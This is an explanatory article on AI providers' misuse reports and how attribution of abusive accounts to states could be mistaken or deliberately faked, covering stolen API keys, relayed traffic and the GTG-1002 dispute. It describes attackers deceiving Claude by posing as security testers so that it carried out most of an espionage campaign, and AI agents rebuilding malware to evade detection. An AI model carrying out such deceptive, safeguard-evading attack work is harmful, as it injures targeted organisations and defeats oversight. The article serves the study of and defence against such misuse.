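# False flag misuse of AI systems: could a state frame a rival through AI companies' abuse detection?

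## What is a false flag on an AI platform?

A false flag is an operation designed to make a particular other party take the blame. The term comes from naval warfare, in which ships sometimes flew another country's flag to deceive an enemy. On an AI platform, state A might open accounts with a chatbot company and use them for hacking or propaganda in a way meant to look like the work of state B. If the company noticed the abuse, banned the accounts and published a report naming B, a government might punish B for A's actions, perhaps with sanctions or restrictions on what B's firms may buy.

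The company in this story is a provider, meaning it runs an AI model and can see how its accounts use it. A misuse report is the provider's published description of the abuse. The best-known ones come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. State A's aim is framing, which means making a chosen party look guilty. Most deception on AI platforms has a less ambitious aim, but the two are easy to confuse.

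### What a false flag is not

Many people who misuse chatbots only want to avoid being identified. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators, very likely in Russia, who told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Their posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a street address in Israel. The address made the institute look respectable, but nothing in the case suggests that the operators wanted anyone to blame Israel. If investigators name nobody, people who are hiding have succeeded but a framer has failed, because a framer needs the investigators to blame B.

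An operation that hides its origin can still throw suspicion on others. OpenAI found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes a similar case. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives appeared to control a research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and that its local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. A false front of this kind is an invented organisation that conceals who controls it, which differs from a false flag because it does not require a real party to take the blame.

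Using a contractor also differs from a false flag. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that a state or party gains plausible deniability when it hires a marketing firm to run its propaganda. But the firm did do the work, so a report that names only the firm is incomplete but doesn't accuse anyone falsely.

In an honest misattribution, analysts name the wrong actor without anyone having steered them to it. A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) shows how that could happen. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts whose operators wrote in Korean, kept hours that fitted the time zones of China and Korea, and worked on tools and themes that overlapped with an outside security firm's findings on North Korea. This was consistent with what the security community believes about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not make the attribution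 independently. A less careful team would have named North Korea, and might have been right. If it had been wrong, the explanation could have been coincidence rather than deception.

Last, a guilty state can claim that someone framed it. B can say this just as easily if it did use the chatbot, so a denial alone is not evidence either way. A denial becomes more credible when it comes with evidence that outsiders can check, such as records showing that someone else held the account. False flags are awkward for providers partly because a state that did what a report alleges can point to the possibility of one.

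### Account, operator, sponsor

Attribution, the judgement of who is responsible, has three levels. At the account level, the provider decides which accounts did the harm and who they belong to. The operator level concerns the person or team using those accounts, and the sponsor level concerns the state or other body that the operator serves. A published case can have a firm finding at one level and none at the next, as these examples show. Anthropic published all of them except the Korean-language case, which OpenAI published.

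| Case | Account | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites aimed at six continents | One account | LKM Company, an advertising agency in France | Unknown customers; no evidence of direction by a government |
| Fake Bengali news favouring the Awami League | 29 accounts used in rotation | One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh | No proof that the party directed or paid for it |
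| Attempts to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Accounts used by a Chinese-language actor | A contractor rather than a state organ, with low confidence | Chinese state security |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One account | A single actor | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence |
| Korean-language malware work | A cluster of accounts | Korean-language operators | Not attributed |

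A deceiver may need to fool investigators at only one of these levels, since each judgement depends on the one below it. At the account level, for example, criminals steal the keys that customers use to access a provider's models. Anthropic says a thief gains something to sell, computing that someone else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears under the key's legitimate owner. The provider's logs would then accurately show that the customer's key was used. If that customer were a state company in B, an analyst who looked no further would conclude that B sponsored the activity.

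Identifying an account's operator as a known hacking group can also identify a government sponsor, because security companies have already linked many of the groups they name to governments. For example, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes Forest Blizzard as a Russian military intelligence actor linked to Unit 26165 of the GRU. An analyst who decides that an account belongs to Forest Blizzard therefore also attributes it to Russia, without having to examine the question of sponsorship again.

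An attribution can also be correct at every lower level but wrong about who commissioned the operation. The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles, including 318 about the Democratic Republic of Congo that typically took the Congolese government's side. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. It could easily have named the Congolese government as the client, but it reported that it could not confirm who had commissioned the content. Governments mostly care about who the client is, which is also what a provider can see least well from its own servers.

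Framing a rival is still not easy, because investigators compare the levels with one another. A story planted at one level has to fit the evidence they find at the other two. When three accounts used by Iranian propaganda bodies came to light, for example, Anthropic compared what the users had said about their jobs and institutions with public records of the people involved.

### From detection to publication

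A misuse case passes through six stages, though not always in a neat order: automated detection, human investigation, a ban, attribution, sharing and publication.

Detection usually starts with software. Anthropic trains its systems to pick up signals that people leave when they use a chatbot to plan a campaign, choose its targets and write its material, often before anything has reached the public. Other cases start with tips from outsiders. The research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI led it to a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. False evidence can therefore enter an investigation at the start, through what a user types or what an informant passes on.

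People then investigate. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), its staff use the company's own models to follow leads and assess an actor's goals. They look for patterns across many exchanges, because a single request to translate a text or fix code may be innocent. Anthropic cannot directly observe an influence operation once it goes live, so its investigators turn to open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. Corroboration should come from such outside sources, but only if the suspected deceiver could not also have shaped them, which rules out a website that the same operators built, however well it matches the account.

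The next stage is the ban, which the provider carries out alone. To justify it, the provider only has to know that an account broke the rules, not on whose behalf. In the Korean-language case, OpenAI disabled every account without naming a government. A ban is a defeat for someone who only wants to hide, but a framer would expect it and even need it, since accounts that no provider ever catches cannot incriminate B.

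A false flag is meant to corrupt the attribution stage. At this stage, the provider's threat intelligence team, which finds, tracks and describes hostile actors, compares the case with what others have published. Anthropic wrote that its attribution of one Russian espionage group was "consistent with public reporting" linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This comparison is reasonable, but it can carry over errors from the older reporting, and a skilful imitation of the behaviour described there would also mislead the team.

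Providers then send one another indicators, which are observable traces, such as an internet address or a feature of a file, that link activity to an actor. They also pass intelligence to authorities where they think it appropriate. In 2024, Microsoft committed to notifying other AI companies when it sees a hostile actor on their services, and to sending data so that they can verify the finding. Sharing can help identify actors, as when OpenAI connected an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had banned a year earlier under the name "A2Z". But if a second company repeats the first one's judgement without evidence of its own, it adds only the appearance of agreement. Officials may also act on shared intelligence before any outsider can question it.

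After the provider publishes its report, other people act on it. Security teams block the listed addresses, social media companies look for the listed accounts, journalists write about the country named in the headline, and legislators read the coverage. All of them have less of the evidence than the provider had. Safeguards are possible at every stage, from vetting tips to wording the final report, but a wrong name is easiest to correct before the provider releases it.

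### A short history of misuse reports

OpenAI and Microsoft made the first joint disclosure on 14 February 2024. It covered five groups, two affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were routine, such as translation, debugging, basic scripting and searches of public information, but they also included drafting phishing emails. OpenAI found that its models gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities". The leads came from Microsoft, which was then tracking more than 300 hostile actors. Microsoft had collected data on activity from servers and other infrastructure it already associated with known groups, and passed the results to OpenAI.

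The next reports covered propaganda. In 2024, a year with many elections, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) in May and *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) in October. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described actors, apparently from China, who seemed to have used or tried to use another American laboratory's models as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November of that year. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in total.

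In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that hostile activity seldom stays on one platform, and in March Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers building AI into their routine work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, described accounts, probably Chinese, that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, a subject in which OpenAI has a commercial interest. Anthropic's September report described the most serious case, a Russian espionage group that had targeted more than 20 organisations and whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A state wrongly named in 2024 would have been accused of asking for help with scripts, whereas one wrongly named in 2026 might be accused of attacking a foreign ministry.

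In online discussion of the first disclosure, some readers found it suspicious that all five groups belonged to countries at odds with the United States. One version of this objection added that OpenAI would hardly have noticed if the leads Microsoft supplied were false. That second point has some force. OpenAI could see what the accounts had done, but it was Microsoft that linked the infrastructure to, for example, Russian military intelligence.

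Later reports partly address the complaint about the list of countries. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* included comment spam apparently from the Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, and a likely scam from Cambodia. Anthropic's September 2026 report names the French agency LKM, an Istanbul technology company that sold an election-manipulation platform, and an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The finding against officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner, is stronger evidence than the rest because it concerns government officials rather than private firms.

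The selection is still not neutral. OpenAI says its mission includes keeping AI tools from authoritarian regimes that would use them to control their citizens or coerce other states. It also bars users in Russia and North Korea from its services. Anthropic chose its cases as the most notable it had found and does not present them as typical. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts had largely applauded the September report, but that it gave no broader figures for the scale of misuse the company detects. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether friendly states misuse the models less, get caught less, or just appear less often in published reports.

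## How do AI companies decide which state is behind an account?

Providers can seldom identify who is behind an account from a single fact. Their investigators combine several traces, most of them weak, from technical records, what the user types or uploads, and outsiders. The table lists the main kinds of trace. Its last column is a rough judgement of how hard each would be to fake for someone who knows the provider is looking.

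| Evidence | What it can show | Level | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt language and script | The user's working language, and sometimes where they learned to write it | Operator | Low for a few prompts, higher over months of fluent office work |
| Working hours | A likely time zone, and whether the activity is somebody's job | Operator | Low, since anyone can keep another country's hours |
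| Network address and VPN use | Where the traffic seems to come from, and which accounts share equipment | Account, sometimes operator | Low for a country, high for one institution's own network |
| Payment and phone data | A registered name, a bank or a country | Account | Moderate, because criminals trade in verified accounts |
| What users say about themselves | Job, employer, location | Operator and sponsor | Very low for one remark, moderate for a consistent career |
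| Uploaded documents | The internal business of an institution | Sponsor | Low for a plausible forgery, high for genuine unpublished papers |
| Matches with posts or intrusions elsewhere | That the user took part in an outside operation, or knew of it | Operator | Low if the operation is already public, high if the chat came first |
| Earlier public reporting | Resemblance to a known group | Operator, and through it the sponsor | Moderate, since the reports describe what to imitate |
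| Tips | Where to look, and sometimes whom to suspect | Any | Low to send, higher if the tip has to survive checking |

### Language, hours and addresses

OpenAI's "Silver Lining Playbook" case rests mostly on the first three rows. A small set of ChatGPT accounts drafted English emails offering lucrative consulting work to American state officials and policy analysts in business and finance. The supposed senders worked for Nimbus Hub Consulting, a Hong Kong firm. But the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong mostly uses Traditional ones. They were active mainly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, services that replace a user's internet address with another. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China".

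The script was the most useful clue, because Hong Kong keeps the same time as Beijing and the hours alone could not have separated the two. Singapore also keeps that time and uses Simplified characters, so neither clue excludes it. The VPNs point slightly towards mainland China, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT in Singapore but not on the mainland, and a user in Singapore would have less need for one. "Likely" seems about right for this evidence.

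None of this evidence identifies a sponsor. The draft emails flattered the target, promised easy money and tried to move quickly to a video call, a familiar pattern in approaches by foreign intelligence services. OpenAI considered them a possible recruitment attempt, but it named no agency and could not tell whether anyone had sent them.

Working hours are more useful when investigators also have a name. In OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), the activity also fitted mainland Chinese business hours, and the accounts produced Spanish articles that appeared on Latin American news sites. Almost all of those sites credited the same individual, and some connected that person to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. Investigators could then look into a specific company, whereas the time zone alone covers well over a billion people.

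The language of a user's prompts can suggest the wrong state even when nobody is trying to deceive the provider. In a case from February 2026, several ChatGPT users prompted mainly in Russian and produced comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. OpenAI traced different parts of the activity to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also to Argentina and Kazakhstan, and connected the Pakistani part to an operator for hire. It did not attribute the campaign to any state, although an analyst who relied on the language might have suspected the Russian government.

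The language of a prompt is better evidence of a user's origin than the language of the finished text, because chatbots write well in languages that their users cannot speak. The operator who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria spoke no Arabic, according to Anthropic, but kept up conversations in Syrian dialect for days. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users who posed online as Americans from various backgrounds but prompted in Simplified Chinese. Another user, who praised Russia on fake African news pages, prompted mostly in English but sometimes pasted in instructions and feedback written in Russian, which the user attributed to a manager. OpenAI judged that this account likely originated in Russia. The pasted text is better evidence than the prompts because it suggests a chain of command as well as a language.

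A VPN by itself reveals very little about who is behind an account. AI providers block some countries, so people there need a VPN to use their chatbots, even for harmless purposes. Antoniuk reported that both the Russian and the Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used VPNs. A state trying to frame a rival could also use one without looking unusual.

IP addresses are more useful for connecting accounts to each other than for identifying the state behind them. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to link two clusters of accounts in a Chinese monitoring operation, and had high confidence that a single actor ran both. In another Chinese case, it noticed two operations using the same commercial VPN exit, which is a weaker link because many unrelated customers use the same exit. Stolen credentials and resellers make attribution harder still, because the account details then belong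 to someone else.

Published cases seldom mention payment records, although a bank may have checked its customer's identity more carefully than a chatbot company did. They mention phone numbers more often, mostly as evidence of evasion. Even verified identities are bought and sold. One criminal group described by Anthropic used software to pass identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, then stored the approved accounts for later use.

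### What users type and upload

People who use a chatbot for office work tell it about the office. This gives providers a kind of evidence that a social media company rarely has, and it decided the case of three Iranian accounts that Anthropic tracks as GTG-34001. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for an actor that abuses AI.)

Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Their documents had those institutions' footers, and they used the vocabulary of "explanatory jihad", an Iranian state doctrine, in both their sessions and their plans. Anthropic tied one account to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry, one to a propaganda office running a "command room" from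 a seminary in Mashhad, and one to the Bina Cultural Observatory.

Anthropic then checked the individuals against open sources, which confirmed the roles of the people leading the Mashhad command room. This check is necessary, but public records can confirm only that a named official exists and holds a certain post. An impostor could have found the official's name in the same records and used the account. The evidence for the Bina account is stronger because Anthropic linked its activity to a director-level official through both public sources and account telemetry, the technical data that an account produces in use. Anthropic also saw channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards distributing content from the operation.

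Faking all of GTG-34001 would take a lot of work, because the accounts produced manuals, a nine-part plan for foreign influence, and organisational plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader, in the style of a particular bureaucracy. But a framer might not need that much. If the users had mentioned their employer only once or twice, the attribution to named institutions would have been far easier to fake.

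Providers weigh what users say about themselves against other evidence. Anthropic described an actor who claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the American defence sector while drafting plans for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon. It assessed that the actor was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, though it could not say which. In a case closer to a false flag, the developers of a drone swarm claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic said it could not verify the claim and judged them to be a small freelance team, not a Russian state body. The claim was probably salesmanship, and it did not fit the other evidence, which included eight other accounts used for ordinary freelance work. Someone deliberately framing a state would presumably try harder to make the other evidence fit the claim.

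Uploaded documents can directly identify the sponsor. In the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, a master file that the operator reused across hundreds of sessions listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic also found that the operator funded the social media network that spread the material. The funding matters as evidence because a document can name anyone as its reader. Operators like these now routinely forge documents. The Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic forged papers from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry, using the original design files. A letterhead in an uploaded file therefore proves little until someone traces the file to its source.

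Work documents can also lead investigators to attribute other operations to the same state. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives had used the chatbot to update their bosses, and that this revealed information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Investigators value such reports because the writer seems to have had no reason to lie to a chatbot about finished work, but operators do exaggerate to their superiors. Since February 2024, when providers began publishing what they find in accounts, any state that follows the subject has also known that someone may read the chats.

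### Matches outside the platform

The best check on a user's story is an event the user could not have learned about from the news. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, now apparently under way without ChatGPT. The report mentioned a rare Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found small numbers of posts from late October on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, with memes on two themes from the plan, Takaichi's supposed far-right links and American tariffs.

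This match is persuasive because the request for a plan came before the posts appeared. After that, a stranger could have described them. Another match in the same case is weaker because the information was already public. The user described a website, styled a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that published dissidents' personal information. OpenAI recognised it as one it had exposed in May 2024, so anyone could have read about it by then.

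Foreknowledge connects the user with the people who posted, but it doesn't show which government they worked for, because the chats and posts would match just as well if a team employed by another government had written both. OpenAI linked the user to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The evidence available to it for that link was the content of the status reports, their resemblance to tactics that American prosecutors had earlier alleged against Chinese police, and any account data it did not publish.

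A match between AI output and published text is harder to fake when the text appears on a channel the suspected party controls. One cluster of accounts wrote posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Some of the text appeared on Rybar's own branded accounts and website, where an outsider cannot normally publish. Other text appeared on accounts with no declared tie to Rybar. OpenAI found six tweets from a single batch of seven on six different X accounts, but could not confirm how they had reached those accounts. In another case, a post on Sputnik Africa's X account exactly matched text written with Claude, which supported Anthropic's high-confidence finding that four users had supplied Russian state media. To fake a match on a rival's own channel, a state would need to get its text past the rival's editors.

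### Older reports and tips

The attribution of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware automatically, depends heavily on comparison with earlier work. Anthropic described one operator as a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The actor scanned more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to infect the devices of selected guests. Microsoft had reported on that technique in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch.

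The breadth of the targeting is the strongest evidence for attributing this activity to Russia. A criminal might steal one drone company's software to sell it, but few parties other than Russia would want all of these things. Some targets fit less well, such as a maritime body in Southeast Asia and a technology authority in North Africa, but they hardly rule Russia out, because an intelligence service has many customers.

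Anthropic tied the actor to Midnight Blizzard only by calling its attribution "consistent with" public reporting. This is a weaker claim than it may seem, because the same activity could also be consistent with another Russian service or a contractor. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* used slightly firmer wording, describing the actor's actions as aligned with Russian state espionage and "matching behaviors linked to Midnight Blizzard". Such a shift is to be expected when a news story restates a cautious claim.

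A tip raises a different difficulty, because the person who prompts an inquiry may also end up confirming its findings. The Central African case, GTG-04001, began when investigators at All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the network. The user, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, ran daily content for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo, and made it read like the work of a Central African journalist. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence organisation descended from the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group, and described the operation as directed by the Russian state.

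Several links connect the account to the Russian state. The chats and the station's coordination with Russian state media show what the user did and to whom the content was useful. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The final link is an assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023, which Anthropic could hardly have learned from its own logs. Anthropic wrote that the outside reporting both helped start its review and "independently confirmed the identities" of those involved. The reporting was independent of Anthropic, but because it supplied both the tip and the confirmation, a mistake in it could have affected both.

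There is no sign of such a mistake, and the chats contain material that a tipster could not have planted, including employment contracts that required loyalty to the Central African president and to Russia. Tips from other platforms carry less of this risk when each company holds separate data. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes an investigation that followed a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta could see the fake social media accounts, and OpenAI could see who was writing for them.

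OpenAI was more cautious about Politology in October 2026. Antoniuk reported that the company found evidence suggesting connections between the false research centre in Latin America and Politology, but did not attribute the campaign to any specific actor. The two companies had different cases, so their evidence may have differed in strength, but readers cannot tell from the reports whether that is the reason or whether the companies apply different standards.

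### Sophistication is no longer a clue

CyberScoop notes that for decades investigators treated sophisticated operations as a sign of state sponsorship and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. They did so because finding unknown software flaws, writing custom malware and handling many victims at once took teams of specialists, and few employers other than governments paid such teams to break into foreign ministries.

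Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign that a state is behind it. In one of its cases, a single French-speaking activist used stolen keys to attack 42 targets connected with European politics, got into at least 14, and built a search engine for exposing people affiliated with a political movement. A group in Changsha, China, two of whose operators were undergraduates, used an automated process to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective took access tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A state espionage group used broadly similar methods.

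Analysts can no longer use skill to rule out a private group, and they can't easily use custom tools to tell groups apart, because several operations have used publicly available attack frameworks or adaptations of them. Clumsy English in a phishing email also once hinted at a foreign author, but anyone can now use a model to correct it.

Anthropic suggests that intent is now the main difference between classes of attacker. Investigators have to infer intent from conduct, such as which victims the operator chose, what it took, and whether it demanded a ransom or kept quiet. These clues are useful when the operator isn't thinking about attribution, but less so when it wants to frame another state and chooses victims partly for how the choice will look. For example, quiet theft of Ukrainian drone designs would suggest Russia no matter who did it, though a state trying to frame Russia this way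 would have to steal the designs, or at least try to.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Of the published attributions, the one in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) drew the most attention and is the hardest to evaluate. The report describes an operation, detected in mid-September 2025, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in mainly to approve the next stage.

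The full report attributes the attack, without qualification, to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", which Anthropic named GTG-1002. The shorter announcement published with it expresses high confidence in that attribution. Neither explains how Anthropic reached the conclusion. The full report has 13 pages on how the attack worked, but it doesn't give the language the prompts were written in, the operators' working hours, their network addresses or any comparison with a known Chinese group. The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

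Security researchers soon complained that the report contained no indicators, such as the addresses, domains and file signatures used in the attack. Companies could have used these to check whether the same attackers had attacked them, and rival analysts could have compared the infrastructure with that of groups they already followed. Outsiders instead had to take on trust both that the campaign happened as described and that China was behind it.

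Part of the gap is understandable, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source testing tools and file signatures would have identified little else. But the attack also used servers to run commands and receive signals from victims' machines, and the addresses of those servers could have been published. Anthropic said it had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. This answers the practical complaint for the victims but not for anyone else, and outsiders still cannot test the attribution.

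Anthropic has since partly addressed this criticism. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for GTG-20006 and several other cases, which lets other companies look for the same activity. Indicators alone do not prove sponsorship, since an address shows where an attack came from and not who ordered it, but they give other analysts evidence they can use to challenge an attribution.

Anthropic's own later report weakens the public case further. In its 2025 report, Anthropic stressed that the operation was well resourced and professionally coordinated, on a scale typical of states. Ten months later, it wrote that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, so operating that way is now weak evidence of a state. The later report also calls the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is less certain than the original wording, though this may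 be loose drafting rather than a change of mind.

None of this shows that the attribution was wrong. Anthropic had the accounts, the prompts and ten days of mapping the operation, and it may well have had strong evidence that it didn't want to reveal to the attackers. But outsiders could not use what it published to check whether the attribution was well founded or whether someone had tried to mislead the company. The political response, covered in a later section, came without such a check.

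### How sure is "likely"?

Providers express doubt in different vocabularies, and the words do not translate neatly into one another.

OpenAI mostly uses adverbs to show how confident it is in an attribution. In February 2026 it wrote that a scam "very likely originated in Cambodia" and that the Nimbus Hub accounts "likely originated in China". Some of its wording is looser. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) concerns people "apparently linked to" Chinese government entities, and its June 2025 report includes influence attempts "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. American intelligence agencies define "likely" as roughly 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as roughly 80 to 95 percent, but OpenAI's February 2026 report attaches no numbers to these words.

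The words that describe an account's link to a country need as much attention as the adverbs that express confidence. "Originated in China" describes only a location, so it could apply to a ministry, a marketing firm or a student. "Linked to" and "associated with" could mean that the operator works for a state, contracts for it or sympathizes with it. A headline writer can easily turn any of these phrases into "China did it" without noticing that the claim is now about who sponsored the activity rather than who carried it out.

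Anthropic more often uses the intelligence agencies' three levels of confidence, which describe how good the evidence is. A level may apply to only one claim in a case. In the Syrian recruitment case, Anthropic had low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security and not a state organ itself, but it gave no level for its broader description of the operation as aligned with the Chinese government. In one of the Chinese monitoring cases, it was moderately confident that a contractor was working for government clients and highly confident that two sets of accounts belonged to the same actor. Separate levels are more informative than a single label for a whole case, but Anthropic doesn't always give them. It uses only the phrase "consistent with" for GTG-20006, which is among the most serious accusations in the report.

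Microsoft and Google include part of their judgement about an attacker in the name they give it. Microsoft names groups after weather, and the second word gives the country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. A cluster that its analysts do not yet understand is called Storm, followed by a number. Google's Mandiant analysts similarly use the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". These provisional names are useful because they let a company warn people about an attacker without accusing anyone. The drawback of a permanent name like Midnight Blizzard is that it does not show how strong the evidence for the country was or whether anyone has reviewed it since.

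The companies are fairly open about what they cannot establish. In the case of the Iranian opposition group MEK, Anthropic found that at least four of the people involved worked for official outlets of the group's political wing. It thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control the leadership had. In the case of the Chinese law enforcement user, OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove all the claims, because some required data that only social media platforms hold and others concerned offline events.

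These caveats mostly concern what an operation achieved. In writing about a Cambodian romance scam, OpenAI warned that its main evidence was the scammers' own inputs, and that it could not independently verify the sums they said they were making. Claims about users' employers and locations often rest on the same kind of evidence. Anthropic checked these details against outside records in GTG-34001 and said so, but in many published attributions it is unclear how much evidence would remain if the user had been lying.

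## How can misuse be recorded under the wrong name?

Misuse can be recorded under the wrong name even when the user doesn't lie to the chatbot. In several published cases, the logs were accurate and nobody had lied to the chatbot about who they were, but the account belonged to someone else because a thief had taken it over or another company had passed the request along. Propagandists also pretend to be from countries other than their own. These things happen often enough that the name on an account is only a starting point for working out who was responsible. Most of them, though, would be of little use to a state that wanted to blame a particular rival.

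### Stolen keys

Businesses mostly reach a provider's models through an API key, a long password that their software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. The key identifies the customer but not the person using it, which is why Anthropic counts hiding one's identity among the things a thief gains by stealing a key.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 attacked 42 political targets, running the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software found keys that customers had left exposed in public and rotated between them, so the hacking blended in with the customers' own traffic. An investigator who looked at only one of those customers might have suspected an employee with political motives.

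Anthropic doesn't explain how it worked out that one person was responsible. It may have noticed the same targets and tools recurring among customers who had nothing else in common. Rotating the keys made any single owner less likely to notice, but it also spread the campaign across accounts that only the provider could compare.

Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective switched to victims' keys once they had them. While using one stolen key for roughly three weeks, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One of them also worked on a shop for stolen payment cards, whose web address imitated that of the French national police. Anthropic thinks the address was just branding, but the key's owner would still have looked like the source of several crimes.

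In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal known as GTG-50020 tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys to several AI providers. The criminal then used the keys to continue attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to get into an unreleased Claude model. If two providers compared their records after a theft like this, both might find abuse under the vendor's name and treat the match as confirmation that the vendor was responsible, even though both records resulted from the same theft.

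Many thieves sell stolen keys instead of using them. Brokers supply the keys to proxy resellers, intermediaries that pass many people's requests to a provider through accounts they control. The resellers use up one stolen key and replace it with the next. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their real Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. A customer who only wanted a discount could end up as the registered owner of an account that strangers were using.

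When someone misuses a stolen account or key, the AI company records the misuse under the owner's name. If investigators don't check whether the owner made the requests, they will also misidentify the operator and sponsor. They can ask the owner for evidence, such as network logs showing that the requests came from elsewhere, or a copy of the key that was in public code before the abuse began. But even the public copy proves only that someone else could have used the key.

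These thieves took whatever keys they could find, and none seems to have chosen a key to incriminate its owner. Anthropic doesn't serve customers in China, Russia or Iran, so it has issued few if any legitimate keys there to steal. A stolen key is therefore more useful for implicating a company in a country Anthropic serves, such as France or the United Arab Emirates, than for implicating the Russian government.

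### Relayed traffic

A company can also send its own customers' requests to another company's model without telling them. Anthropic accuses two Chinese AI developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this in 2026. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi models, but the company forwarded some of their requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers. DeepSeek did much the same to selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Anthropic says both companies kept at least some of the exchanges for distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

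In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. But those totals cover each company's whole distillation campaign, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges began with an unsuspecting customer.

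Some of these customers worked on sensitive matters. Anthropic thinks one was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That customer uploaded surveillance data about a single person, from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Another was an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and the relayed requests exposed working credentials for a government database. Engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police were also using Claude without knowing it.

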